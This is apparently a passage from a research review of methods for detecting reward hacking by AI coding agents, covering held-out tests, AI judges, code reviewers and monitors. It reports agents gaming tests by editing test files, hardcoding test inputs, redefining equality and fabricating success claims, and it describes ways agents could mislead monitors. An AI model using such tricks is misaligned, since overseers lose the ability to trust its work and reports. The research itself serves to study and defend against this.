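An edit to a test can also be a legitimate repair. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could reasonably "fix" the tests for an ambiguous problem so that they accept every correct answer. An alarm about a changed test is therefore a reason to read the edit and check whether it made the test more or less faithful to the task.

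The file check missed all 13 hardcoded submissions, because hardcoding doesn't require touching the tests. It can also miss tampering in other files. In Countdown-Code, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target and can edit both the solution file and the test file. A wrong answer can pass only if the model has altered the puzzle or the checker, so comparing both files with the originals catches every case. Khalifa and colleagues found that one trained model cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test file, so a monitor checking only that file would have caught nearly all of its cheating. The same monitor would have missed another model's cheating entirely, because that model always changed the target number in the solution file.

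### Judges that read only the final code

The AI judges in EvilGenie received the problem statement and the final code, with instructions to distinguish reward hacking from heuristic solutions and legitimate attempts. Gabor and colleagues tried seven models as judges on the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code.

On the well-posed problems, GPT-4.1 and an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors. GPT-5 raised one false alarm, over an honest solution with an adjustable parameter. GPT-3.5 Turbo missed every gamed submission. Only four of the 290 submissions on these problems were gamed, so catching them all is weak evidence that a judge rarely misses gaming. A judge that missed a quarter of such cases on average would still catch all four about a third of the time.

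The human labels also have a gap, because a gamed solution that every detector missed was probably recorded as honest. The researchers reviewed 27 submissions, mainly those that a judge or another detector had flagged, and spot-checked some of the rest. False alarms are less of a concern because a person checked each one.

The judges had more trouble with the nine faulty problems, where GPT-5 missed two gamed submissions and raised two false alarms. Both misses involved a problem that asked for positive integers but had a test that wrongly expected a zero. The agents added special logic to produce the zero. The judge had not seen the tests, so the code could easily have looked like a misunderstanding of the problem. Giving the judge the visible tests would have helped more here than using a better judge.

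The false alarms came from solutions that calculated the right number and then hardcoded how many decimal places to print, because the tests demanded an arbitrary format. The agent had solved the problem, but its code contained values copied from the tests, and a judge who sees only the final code has to guess why those values are there.

Gabor and colleagues conclude that judges work very well on unambiguous contest problems and that held-out tests add little. They also expect larger codebases to be harder for judges. However, held-out tests usually cost less to run than a judge, and comments in the code cannot change their results.

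### Tests that contradict the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) tried to remove the ambiguity by making honest success impossible. They altered tests to contradict the written task and told agents to follow the task. For example, an agent might have to write a function that recognises prime numbers, but one test requires it to return False for 7, so a correct function fails. An agent can pass by adding a special case for 7, but then it has departed from the task, knowingly or unknowingly.

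Each problem has two versions. The "one-off" version changes one expected answer. The "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so that the same input must produce two different outputs. The researchers made both versions of 103 LiveCodeBench problems and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the original correct patch or with no patch. They could not do the same for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

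Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times with feedback. The main instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if the agents found a flawed one. GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems.

Agents cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the test inputs, counting calls so that a function could return a different result the second time, or redefining equality. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, test edits made up more than 79 percent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods regularly. A check for edited test files would therefore catch much more of the cheating by some agents than by others.

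### Could an honest agent pass?

Zhong and colleagues treat every pass as cheating, which is convincing for many of the runs. A longer version of *ImpossibleBench* describes a task whose test required one error code to equal two different strings. GPT-5 wrote the feature correctly, recognised that the test contradicted itself and at first decided to submit its work without passing. After five failed attempts, it wrapped the error code in an object that compared as equal to any string and had no use except to pass the test.

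The one-off tests are less clear-cut because developers sometimes use tests to settle what a vague description means, so an agent could honestly take a changed answer as a clarification. This is hard to believe when the question is whether 7 is prime, but more plausible for an obscure setting in a web framework. No sensible reading of the task can satisfy a conflicting test, so passing one is better evidence of gaming.

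Even there, the agent may be breaking a rule without gaming the task. In another run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed a bug correctly and found that a test made a false claim about Python. It reversed the claim, disobeying a direct instruction to leave the tests alone, and reported the change in its final summary. The code did what the user wanted and the agent hid nothing, so calling this gaming seems wrong. Gabor and colleagues also object that correcting a bad test is arguably desirable.

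The wording of the instructions also greatly affected how often agents cheated. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with a loose prompt and 1 percent with the strictest one, which told it to stop if a test was flawed. For o3, the strictest prompt reduced the rate from over 85 percent to 33 percent. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, which is impossible on these problems. An agent that chose the tests under that prompt therefore had some basis for doing so, and much more excuse than one that did the same under the strictest prompt.

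Letting agents flag a task for human attention and end the run had a similar effect. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A monitor's input should therefore include the agent's instructions and whether the agent had an acceptable way to give up.

Experiments with the smaller model Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B raise the same question of whether a model honestly trusted the tests. The model received short Python exercises with deliberately wrong visible tests, and passing those tests counted as a hack. A prompt that encouraged hardcoding produced hacks in 23.1 percent of runs, and a monitor reading the model's reasoning caught 93.7 percent of them. A prompt that encouraged careful study of the examples produced hacks in 3.7 percent of runs, but the monitor caught only 41.7 percent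 of those. In the hacks the monitor did not flag, the model may have been hiding what it knew, or it may have believed that the examples showed what the user wanted, in which case the monitor was right to find nothing suspicious.

### How well monitors caught the cheating

Zhong and colleagues then gave full transcripts of passing runs to two monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. There were 193 transcripts from the impossible LiveCodeBench problems and 2,371 from the impossible SWE-bench tasks. For comparison, the monitors also read transcripts of successful runs on the original problems.

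The monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught only 42 to 50 percent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. They missed the rest even though their prompt warned them that agents might use backward compatibility as an excuse and told them to answer "cheating" whenever they were unsure.

One of the missed cases involved that excuse. The task was to make Django's MySQL code use the current names for two settings instead of outdated ones. The altered test expected the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the correct version, then reversed the priority after the test failed and explained that it was maintaining backward compatibility. The monitor accepted this explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agent invented a justification or misunderstood the task. If it misunderstood, the monitor missed a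 defect but was correct not to flag it as cheating.

The false alarm rate is also uncertain. Most of the flagged runs that the researchers checked on the original problems were real cheating, so the flag rate is only an upper limit on false alarms. The comparison runs all passed their tests, so the experiment doesn't measure how often these monitors would flag an agent that had honestly failed.

### Keeping the final tests separate

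Researchers in automated program repair have dealt with a version of this problem for more than a decade. Repair systems generate patches until one passes the available tests, and that patch often fails on other inputs. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found the same overfitting in patches by novice programmers.

Their main advice is to separate the tests that guide the search for a patch from those that assess the finished patch. Hiding the test code is not enough, because an agent that can submit repeatedly and learn whether a secret test passed can use the results to adjust its work. Wu and colleagues count such a test as visible to the search. With a properly held-out test, the agent sees neither the contents nor the result until it has finished. EvilGenie used its held-out tests this way.

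Ahmed and colleagues found signs of this kind of leakage when they let models revise patches that had failed a generated test. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet could see the test and other details, 22 more of its patches passed, but 14 of those failed the benchmark's hidden tests. When it was told only that the test was still failing, 14 more patches passed, and 8 of those failed the hidden tests. The samples are small, but hiding the test clearly did not solve the problem.

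Adding more held-out tests can create a different error, rejecting good code. Wu and colleagues describe a project that strengthened the tests for 500 SWE-bench tasks. On inspection, 53 of the tasks had new tests that depended on particular behaviour in the original developer's patch, so a valid alternative could fail. They also cite an audit called PatchDiff, which looked for inputs on which an AI patch and the developer's patch behaved differently. Its researchers examined 77 of the suspicious patches by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct. They could not decide about the other 51, usually because a patch can behave differently from the developer's and still do what the user asked for.

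## The diff alone or the whole repository: studies of AI code reviewers

When tests don't settle a case, a reviewer has to read the code, and that reviewer is often another language model. It can see only the diff, or some or all of the surrounding repository as well. Several research groups have compared these options, but they all measured how well the reviewer finds defects, and none labelled any code as gamed. They compared correct code with faulty code, or the reviewer's comments with comments that people wrote or approved.

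### Two results that seem to conflict

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) collected 350 merged pull requests from open-source projects, along with human reviewers' comments, and tested eight models on 100 of the pull requests. Each model reviewed every one of the 100 with three sets of information. The smallest contained the diff, basic details such as the title, and a short model-written summary of the change. The middle one added extracts of related code, and the largest also included an outline of the relevant tests.

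With the smallest set, the models found between 21 and 31 percent of the issues that humans had raised. (The abstract gives the range as 15 to 31 percent, but the lowest figure in the results table is 21.) All eight models scored worse with the largest set than with the smallest. On a composite scale from 0 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.190 to 0.122 and DeepSeek V3 from 0.181 to 0.118. Both models' scores fell most on issues that depended on unchanged code in the same file, where the extracts should have helped. Kumar advises giving reviewers only the diff.

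OpenAI came to the opposite conclusion. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, compared GPT-5 reading only the diff with GPT-5 able to explore the repository and run code. People rated its comments on recent commits to popular open-source projects. With the diff alone, GPT-5 made many high-impact comments but raised many false alarms. With the extra access, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. The researchers added repository access and code execution together, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI was also evaluating an approach it uses in its own product.

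### More text is not the problem

Kumar attributes the decline to attention dilution, in which a model loses track of the important lines. This is a known problem with long prompts, but these prompts were short, at about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Kumar accepts that length alone can't explain the result and suggests that models struggle to tell changed lines from unchanged ones.

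The way Kumar built the prompts may be a simpler explanation. The extracts from changed files should take up at least 400 tokens, yet the middle prompt was only about 200 tokens longer than the smallest. Something else, possibly the diff, was probably shortened to make room. Kumar does not report how much of the diff each prompt contained. Even the smallest prompt left out part of many changes, because it covered at most four files and the median pull request changed six. The extracts also showed the code as it was before the change, so a model could have reported a fault that the change fixed.

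It is also unclear whether the scores fell because the models missed more issues, invented more, or both. The composite score rewards finding the issues human reviewers raised and subtracts points for fabricated ones, and Kumar gives detection rates only for the smallest prompt.

In *Improving LLM-Based Go Code Review through Issue-List Generation and Context Augmentation*, Sun, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that extra code helped DeepSeek-V3, one of the models whose performance declined in Kumar's test. They gave it 1,438 hunks (continuous blocks of changed lines) from projects written in Go and asked it to list possible issues. A review succeeded if at least one comment led a separate editing model to make exactly the change the human developer had made. The human reviewers' comments succeeded 36.1 percent of the time.

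| Code added to the hunk | Average lines added | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.8% |
| Random blocks from files in the same commit | 149 | 23.0% |
| The function containing the change | 67 | 23.6% |
| Definitions and uses of names in the changed lines | 81 | 23.7% |
| Similar code from files in the same commit | 83 | 24.0% |
| The containing function and similar code | 149 | 25.6% |
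| All three chosen kinds | 216 | 24.9% |

When both were 149 lines long, well-chosen code helped about three times as much as random code. In one case, a new test helper called an old version of an interface, and DeepSeek-V3 detected this only when it was also given a similar file that used the newer version. But adding all three kinds of code did slightly worse than adding the best two, which gives some support to Kumar's worry about distraction.

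The success measure ignores false alarms, which partly explains the disagreement with Kumar. With the best pair of additions, the model's lists grew from 3.1 comments to 4.1 on average, giving it more chances to identify the right issue. When Sun and colleagues allowed only one comment, the same additions raised success by only 1.2 percentage points. DeepSeek-V3 could therefore have found more real issues with extra code and still scored worse on a scale that penalises false claims.

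Extra code can also make an AI reviewer more willing to accept a change. In one project, a human reviewer pointed out that the revised code should still check for an error. DeepSeek-V3 listed this point first when it saw only the hunk, but with the extra code it made four comments that only justified the change. Sun and colleagues found that combining the lists from reviews with and without the extra code raised success to 28.0 percent. A second pass without the extra code added much less, so trying twice explains only part of the gain.

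### Supplied extracts and lookup

Kumar and Sun and colleagues chose the extra code before the review began, whereas OpenAI's reviewer could look up code during the review to check possible problems. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on 200 pull requests in ten programming languages. Its answer key has 1,505 comments, including 391 from the original reviews. Models wrote the other 1,114, and software engineers checked them. The engineers judged that half the comments needed only the hunk, about a third needed the whole file, and 15 percent needed information from outside the file.

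Five models reviewed each hunk along with the pull request's title and description. In some runs they also saw three snippets from the repository, chosen by a search for either shared words or similar meaning. The models also ran inside Claude Code, which could search the repository itself. The table uses F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of known issues found. All figures are percentages.

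| Model | F1, hunk only | F1, with word-matched snippets | F1, agent | Precision, hunk only | Precision, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5 | 14.6 | 16.1 | 8.7 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.7 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 11.0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 6.7 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 14.0 | 14.7 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 15.3 |

The word-matching column includes a correction for what looks like a labelling error. The published recall figures for that method match the paper's breakdown by issue type only if the model names are in a different order. The published order shows a large fall for Claude and a large gain for DeepSeek. In the corrected order, neither search method changed any model's F1 by as much as one point.

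The agent results look like a trade of recall for precision. Precision rose for every model, though barely for GLM, while recall fell from 27–47 percent to 3–10 percent. But Zhang and colleagues also gave the agent much stricter instructions. They told it not to report anything uncertain and to skip most general concerns about code quality, although about 40 percent of the answer key concerned maintainability and readability. An agent that followed these instructions would lose recall even if it used the repository perfectly. The non-agent reviewers also went through the changes one hunk at a time, which encourages more comments.

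Surprisingly, reviewers that saw only the hunk, title and description found 18 to 43 percent of the issues that supposedly needed wider information, while the agents found 3 to 14 percent. Some of these issues may have needed only the description, which Zhang and colleagues counted as wider information. In other cases, the model may have guessed correctly that something elsewhere would break.

*SWE-Review*, a 2026 framework, gives clearer support for lookup. Its reviewer explores the repository, writes a diagnosis and sends the change back for revision. It decided more accurately whether to accept a change than a reviewer given a fixed set of code, and its feedback was more useful for revision. The gains were largest on harder tasks. The reviewer has to decide whether the change solves the problem, which is closer to a monitor's job than matching human comments is.

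Letting a model explore does not always help, though. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), a tool with carefully written prompts had the best average F1, 18.7 percent, and clearly beat an agent. The size of the task also matters. In *Active-SWE* (2026), an agent running GLM-5.2 had to find and fix bugs in a whole repository. It found almost none of the recorded bugs in a single pass, but did much better when it reviewed a few files at a time. A reviewer probably does best when it has a specific change to judge and can look up anything relevant to it.

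### What counts as a correct finding

Kumar and OpenAI also gave credit for different things. In SWE-PRBench, a comment earns full credit only if it matches a human reviewer's comment. A correct comment about something the humans missed does not count as a fabrication, but it can still lower the score. OpenAI's raters judged the comments directly. A reviewer that used the repository to find a real bug nobody had mentioned would do better in OpenAI's evaluation but could do slightly worse in Kumar's.

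Even experts can mark a good finding as a mistake. Zhang and colleagues classed one of Claude's comments as an unverified suspicion and used it as an example of a bad comment. Claude had objected to the condition `if ty.lower().find("cha"):` because `find` returns −1 when the text is absent and Python treats −1 as true, so the condition holds for almost every input. Claude was right about Python, and the condition does look like a bug.

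The wording of the instructions can matter as much as the evidence. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tested AI code reviewers on 100 pull requests from SWE-PRBench. Changing only the prompts raised one review method's F1 from 0.457 to 0.533, moving it from below a single reviewer's score of 0.495 to above it.

These studies mostly resolve the conflict. Kumar's result is good evidence against its particular way of packing extracts into a short prompt, but weak evidence against repository access. OpenAI's result is consistent with the higher precision in AACR-Bench and the better decisions in SWE-Review, although none of these comparisons perfectly isolates the effect of lookup. The evidence that lookup reduces false alarms is stronger than the evidence that it helps reviewers find more defects.

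### Reviewers that reject good code

False alarms can be very common when a model judges whether code meets its requirements. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program. The programs came from more than 700 pairs, each with a supposedly correct version and a buggy one. The models saw no tests. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third added a request for a corrected program if the answer was no.

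Most of the models rejected more programs when the prompt asked for more than a verdict. On one set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26 percent of correct programs when it gave only a verdict and 73 percent when it also had to explain and fix them. On another set, the rate rose from 36 to 88 percent. GPT-4o accepted almost no buggy programs under the fuller prompts, but mainly because it rejected nearly everything.

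Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these rejections. In 48 percent, the model claimed the logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would fail. In 14 percent, it added a requirement that was not in the task. In most of the rest, it claimed there were errors in boundary cases or misread the specification. Complaints about style and speed were rare.

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models. With the original programs and scoring, these models rejected 20 percent of the "correct" programs under the fullest prompt, compared with an average of 61 percent in the original study. Farrag removed "correct" programs that failed stronger tests, then found defects in 79 of those that remained. After these corrections, the models wrongly rejected 3.7 percent of correct programs when asked for a verdict alone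 and 5.9 percent when also asked for an explanation and fix. They accepted only about 1 percent of buggy programs under either prompt.

Suppose 10 of 100 programs are buggy. At the original study's average rates for the fullest prompt, a reviewer would reject about 9 buggy programs and 55 good ones, so only 14 percent of its rejections would be right. At Farrag's corrected rates, it would reject about 10 buggy programs and 5 good ones, so 65 percent of its rejections would be right.

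Farrag also showed the reviewers what happened when the program ran on the examples in its own requirement. This reduced false rejection by only 1.5 percentage points, and by an uncertain 0.4 points after the label corrections. These examples can't confirm or rule out a suspected failure on an input they don't include. The experiment provides little evidence about how much it would help to let a reviewer write and run its own tests, as OpenAI's could, or to give it checked evidence from a stronger test suite.

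### Which results should carry over to gaming

Looking things up in the repository should improve a monitor's precision too, because a suspicious line often has an explanation elsewhere. A hard-coded number may be a constant the project defines, or it may appear only in a visible test. For the four-divisor prime counter, a monitor could check whether the repository already had a correct primality helper, which would make the shortcut harder to excuse. It could also check whether every existing caller used values of n below 100, which would make the shortcut easier to understand, though still wrong for the task as written.

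Repository access is less certain to help a monitor catch more gaming, because a lookup table or a weakened test is often visible in the diff. Access should help more when the evidence is spread across files, for example when the code handles one input specially and only a test explains why. Judging by the AACR-Bench agents, a monitor told to report only problems it is sure of will probably not report ambiguous gaming, so asking it for a suspicion score is safer.

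Repository access also creates a risk that these studies did not test, because they used ordinary development work rather than changes by an agent trying to get past a reviewer. An agent under suspicion may have edited the comments, documentation and tests that the monitor reads. In Sun and colleagues' example, the surrounding code led the model to justify a faulty change even though nobody had written that code to mislead it. A monitor could reduce this risk by comparing the agent's version with a copy of the repository from before the run, and by treating anything the agent added as evidence from the agent itself.

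A reviewer may also have more trouble with code from a model like itself. OpenAI's code writer and reviewer use the same underlying model. When Trębacz and colleagues cut the reviewer's thinking budget, its detection of known issues fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. In everyday use, its comments led to a code change 46 percent of the time on pull requests written entirely by Codex and 53 percent of the time on human-written ones. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but they watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks.

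Over-correction is likely to carry over to code monitors, where it could do more harm. A monitor that invents a requirement will conclude that working code fails the task. If that code passes the visible tests, the monitor may take the pass as a sign of gaming. Asking the monitor to explain how the agent cheated could make the problem worse, much as asking for a fix did in Jin and Chen's experiment, though none of these studies tried such a prompt.

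Removing explanations altogether would be a mistake, because specific ones are easy to check. Farrag found that when reviewers correctly rejected buggy code, 93 percent of their fixes passed the task's tests. In 29 of the 39 cases where Farrag later confirmed a defect in a supposedly correct program, a reviewer had already named it. A monitor could therefore be required to supply an input on which the code fails, and the reviewing side would run it before acting on the verdict. For the four-divisor prime counter, that input could be 121, which would prove that the code is defective but not whether the defect was deliberate.

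## Patches, full transcripts and checked evidence: the weak-reviewer study

The studies of AI code reviewers often changed the tools, prompt and amount of code together. Guo and colleagues kept each reviewer the same and varied only the evidence, so their results show more clearly what a reviewer gains from a patch, a full transcript or an independent check. They compared acceptable patches with defective ones but included no gaming cases, and they describe the defects as benign, so the study mainly tests how well reviewers catch honest errors.

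### The cases and the reviewers

Agents running GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 worked on real issues from open-source projects. Six older or smaller models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, reviewed the results. In the main experiments a reviewer voted five times on each patch, choosing accept, reject or uncertain, and the majority decided.

The benchmark's official tests, which the agents never saw, determined which of the 411 transcripts ended in an acceptable patch. The most informative are 154 by GPT-5.4 and 59 by Gemini, because they include both working and broken patches. Of the GPT-5.4 transcripts, 101 were defective. In 76 of these the agent had left out a branch, a check or some other required behaviour, in 9 it had broken something that used to work, and in 16 it had changed nothing. The other 198 transcripts contain only correct patches and empty submissions,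 so they can't show whether a reviewer catches a subtle defect. Guo and colleagues also used 101 controlled cases, including 34 made by deleting one necessary piece from a correct patch.

Reviewers saw the agent's own patch, summary or full transcript, a set of organised but unchecked notes, or the results of independent checks.

### An omission that looks sound

The Django patch that lets the integer 1 through is one of the 76 omissions. Its diff looks sound unless the reader remembers that Python treats 1 as equal to True. The agent's new test passes the integer 1 to the lookup and expects an error, so it would have failed if it had run on the finished patch. But the harness blocked the agent's first attempt to run it there because the command used an absolute path, and the second attempt found no tests. The agent then used its twelfth and last turn to submit.

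The test is good evidence of an honest error, since an agent that knew about the gap had little reason to write a test that exposes it. A reviewer could have turned this agent-written evidence into checked evidence by running the test. The failure would have revealed the defect, and the fact that the agent wrote the test would have suggested an innocent explanation.

Llama 3.1 8B voted 5–0 to accept this patch when given only the issue and the diff. It voted 5–0 to reject it when given the unchecked notes, one of which mentioned that this kind of comparison can behave surprisingly with 0 and 1. It also voted 5–0 to reject it when given the official test result.

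### Patches and full transcripts

The other omissions were just as hard to see in a diff. A diff shows what the agent changed, so when a branch is missing, there is no line for the reviewer to object to. Llama accepted all nine of these omissions in the set of 32 Django cases that Guo and colleagues used to design the study, and GPT-4.1's catch rate was only 0.27. The reviewers rejected almost no correct patches, but only because they accepted nearly everything.

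Full transcripts did not solve this. They did not give the best balance of catch rate and over-rejection for any of the six reviewers, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B caught only 17 percent of omissions with them. The GPT-5.4 runs lasted at most twelve turns, so extreme length is probably not the main reason. In the Django transcript, the only signs of failure are tool errors and a test run that collected no tests. A reviewer has to recognize that these are not evidence of whether the guard is correct, and then find the mistake without help from the transcript.

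### Organised notes that nobody checked

The notes listed the changed code, the requirements, possible missing work and general warning signs. They can help a great deal if they name the right problem. The researchers removed part of the logic from 15 patches. When the reviewer was told what was missing, Llama's catch rate rose from 0.07 to 1.00 and GPT-4.1's from 0.53 to 1.00. Adding an empty section with the same format did not produce the same gain. However, the researchers knew what was missing because they had removed it themselves.

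On real patches, the notes led reviewers to catch more defects but also to reject more acceptable patches. GPT-4.1 caught 91 percent of the defects in the Django design set but rejected 86 percent of the acceptable patches. Three reviewers given the notes accepted only 12, 5 and 7 of the 61 correct patches in the sets without subtle defects.

The notes for one correct patch to a PHP tool show why. The note-writing program warned that the patch modified a test file, although the agent had only added two test cases. It also warned about unresolved failures in the logs, which came from programs missing from the agent's environment. It rated the main requirement "questionable" because it could not prove that the fix worked. These warnings are mostly accurate, but they also apply to many good patches, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1.

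### Official test results as an upper bound

Guo and colleagues then gave the reviewers the official test results. They used the design set to decide whether each reviewer should also see the unchecked warnings, and fixed that choice before evaluating the other 122 GPT-5.4 cases.

| Reviewer | Catch, unchecked notes | Over-rejection, unchecked notes | Catch, official results | Over-rejection, official results |
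|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.51 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The researchers stress that these figures are an upper bound, because a deployed reviewer would not have the official tests. The same tests also determined which verdict counted as correct, so GPT-4.1's perfect score shows that it can read a decisive result and act on it, which a few lines of code could also do. The score is weak evidence that GPT-4.1 can judge a patch.

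Some reviewers misread clear test results. Guo and colleagues examined 198 wrong rejections by Qwen 2.5 72B and found that 173 contradicted the evidence the model had cited. It would quote a line reporting that the official tests had passed, then conclude that they had failed. Llama made the same mistake in all five votes on the PHP patch, apparently because the bug report described the old, broken behaviour at length. The researchers recommend that a program act directly on a clear test result, so that a small model can't misread it.

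### A cascade without the official tests

To see how much of this a real system could achieve, Guo and colleagues built a cascade that tries cheap checks before asking a model:

1. If the patch is empty, reject it.
2. If static analysis (checking code without running it) finds an error that the patch caused, reject it.
3. Have Gemini 2.5 Pro write a test from the issue and the patch, and run it on the unpatched repository. Discard the test unless it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing. Then run it on the patched repository, rejecting the patch if the test still fails and accepting it if the test passes.
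4. If no check has decided the case, ask Llama 3.1 8B to vote.

The fail-first rule in the third step removes tests that would have passed anyway, but the tests it keeps may still miss the part of the task the agent got wrong. Suppose the repository for the prime-counting task began with a placeholder function that always returned 0. A generated test expecting 4 for n = 10 would fail on the placeholder, so the rule would keep it, but the table, off-by-one and four-divisor versions would all pass it.

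In two of the Django cases, the generated tests were wrong in opposite ways. One covered only some of the required behaviour and passed a patch that failed the official tests. The other checked for more than the issue specified, so even the project's own fix failed it.

On 121 held-out GPT-5.4 cases, the cascade decided 89 percent, with a catch of 0.76 and an over-rejection of 0.66. It was wrong in 33 percent of the cases it decided, whereas rejecting every patch would have been wrong in only 26 percent, because 89 of the 121 patches were defective. The published rates imply that the cascade accepted 19 patches, of which only 4 were acceptable. A rejection had a likelihood ratio of 0.76 ÷ 0.66, or about 1.2, so it was very weak evidence of a defect. Results on the Gemini patches were similar, with an over-rejection of 0.67.

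Of the patches that failed a generated test, 82 percent were defective, while only 30 percent of those that passed one were acceptable. The other published counts imply that these rates represent 9 of 11 patches and 3 of 10. Since 26 percent of all the patches were acceptable, a pass was almost no evidence that a patch was acceptable. A failure was better evidence of a defect, though 74 percent of all the patches were defective. Guo and colleagues conclude that a failed test can support a rejection but that one passing test should not lead to acceptance.

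Most cases never got a usable test, so the cascade sent 85 of the 121 to Llama, which caused 19 of the 21 false rejections. Better test generation would therefore make the tests more reliable and leave fewer cases to a reviewer that mostly guesses.

The researchers also let GPT-4.1 read files, search and run code on 60 of the cases. It decided only about half of them, but its error rate on those was 36 percent for GPT-5.4 patches and 11 percent for Gemini patches, lower than the cascade's 46 and 33 percent on the same sets. The comparison is not quite fair because the cascade decided more cases. GPT-4.1 also ran less than one command per case on average, so this is a weak test of what a reviewer with tools could do.

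### Gaming compared with honest failure

A smaller experiment makes the comparison that Guo and colleagues' study lacks. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) gave an agent running Llama 3.1 8B the simulated office task of matching orders to delivery records. The agent's visible score was the share of orders in its report that it had marked complete. The agent could inflate this score by removing unfinished orders from the report or marking orders complete without doing the work. Honest mistakes, such as a wrong quantity, could also make the score too high.

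A program replayed each run and checked whether the agent had used either trick. Fourteen runs contained an attempt at one of them, and 35 were honest failures. The labels are based on behaviour, so they can't show whether the agent understood that it was cheating.

With the complete log of actions, Llama 3.1 8B as monitor caught 10 of the 14 attempts and flagged 10 of the 35 honest failures. Kezendirane then added notes that a program had computed from the log, such as which required orders the agent had removed. These notes were accurate and nearly gave away the answer. With them, the monitor caught 13 attempts but also flagged 20 honest failures, so the likelihood ratio of a flag fell from 2.5 to about 1.6.

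Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much better, catching between 6 and 11 attempts, depending on the prompt and evidence, and never flagging more than 3 honest failures. It caught fewer attempts with the added notes. Two fixed rules caught all 14 attempts with one false alarm, as expected, because they followed the same definitions as the labels.

A scripted agent padded its report with extra orders it could complete. The rules did not cover this trick and Gemini had not been told about it, and neither caught it. Gemini usually described the padding correctly but flagged none of 25 new examples. Given only the log, Llama flagged all 25 and none of 25 similar honest failures, but in every explanation it wrongly described the agent as removing orders. A reviewer who read those explanations would have had good reason to dismiss a correct alarm.

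### How honest errors appear in a transcript

Knowing what honest errors usually look like helps a monitor recognise them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Human annotators, working from a model's draft, identified the error that decided each run's outcome. The most common cause, at 31 percent, was a false premise, meaning the agent acted on something it had not verified. Another 24 percent came from missing knowledge and 15 percent from neglecting a stated requirement.

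In one run, GPT-5 tried to enter a repository with a command that failed without printing an error. It treated the lack of an error as success and built an entire website in the wrong folder. The mistake surfaced 21 steps later, when the version-control program reported that there was no repository. Every step in between is consistent with the agent mistaking that folder for the right one. Delays like this are common. The median decisive error came at step 7, but the first visible sign of trouble typically appeared around step 16.

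Some runs began with an ordinary mistake and ended with a dishonest report. The agent fabricated success in 26 percent of the failed runs, and 84 percent of the fabrication began at or after the point from which the run never recovered. In such a run, the defect may be an honest error even though the report is dishonest, so a monitor should judge the two separately rather than give a single, misleading verdict.

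A false claim of success is weaker evidence of gaming than deliberate fabrication is, because agents often claim success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found such claims in 45 to 48 percent of failures in some parts of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, but only 3 percent in another. If nearly half of honest failures include such a claim, its likelihood ratio can't be much above 2, even if every gaming agent makes one. Advani also found that AI judges were poor at spotting false success on this benchmark, with an AUC of at most 0.65, and tended to rely on how confidently the agent signed off.

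### Tracing a defect to a false belief

In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the beliefs that led to defects. They collected 400 runs by four open-weight models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and used a model to extract 76,537 checkable claims from the reasoning. An agent then checked each claim against the task, the original repository and library documentation. At least 9.6 percent of the claims were false. The models were wrong about the existing code more than twice as often as about what the task required.

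The researchers then studied the 188 patches that failed their tests. They corrected each patch by hand and searched the agent's reasoning for a false claim that accounted for a defect. They found at least one such claim for 127 patches. To test the link, they replayed each run up to just before submission, told the agent that the claim was wrong and let it revise its work. The agent fixed the linked defect in 162 of 182 replays, or 89 percent. Only 21 of these corrections resolved the whole task, partly because many patches had other defects.

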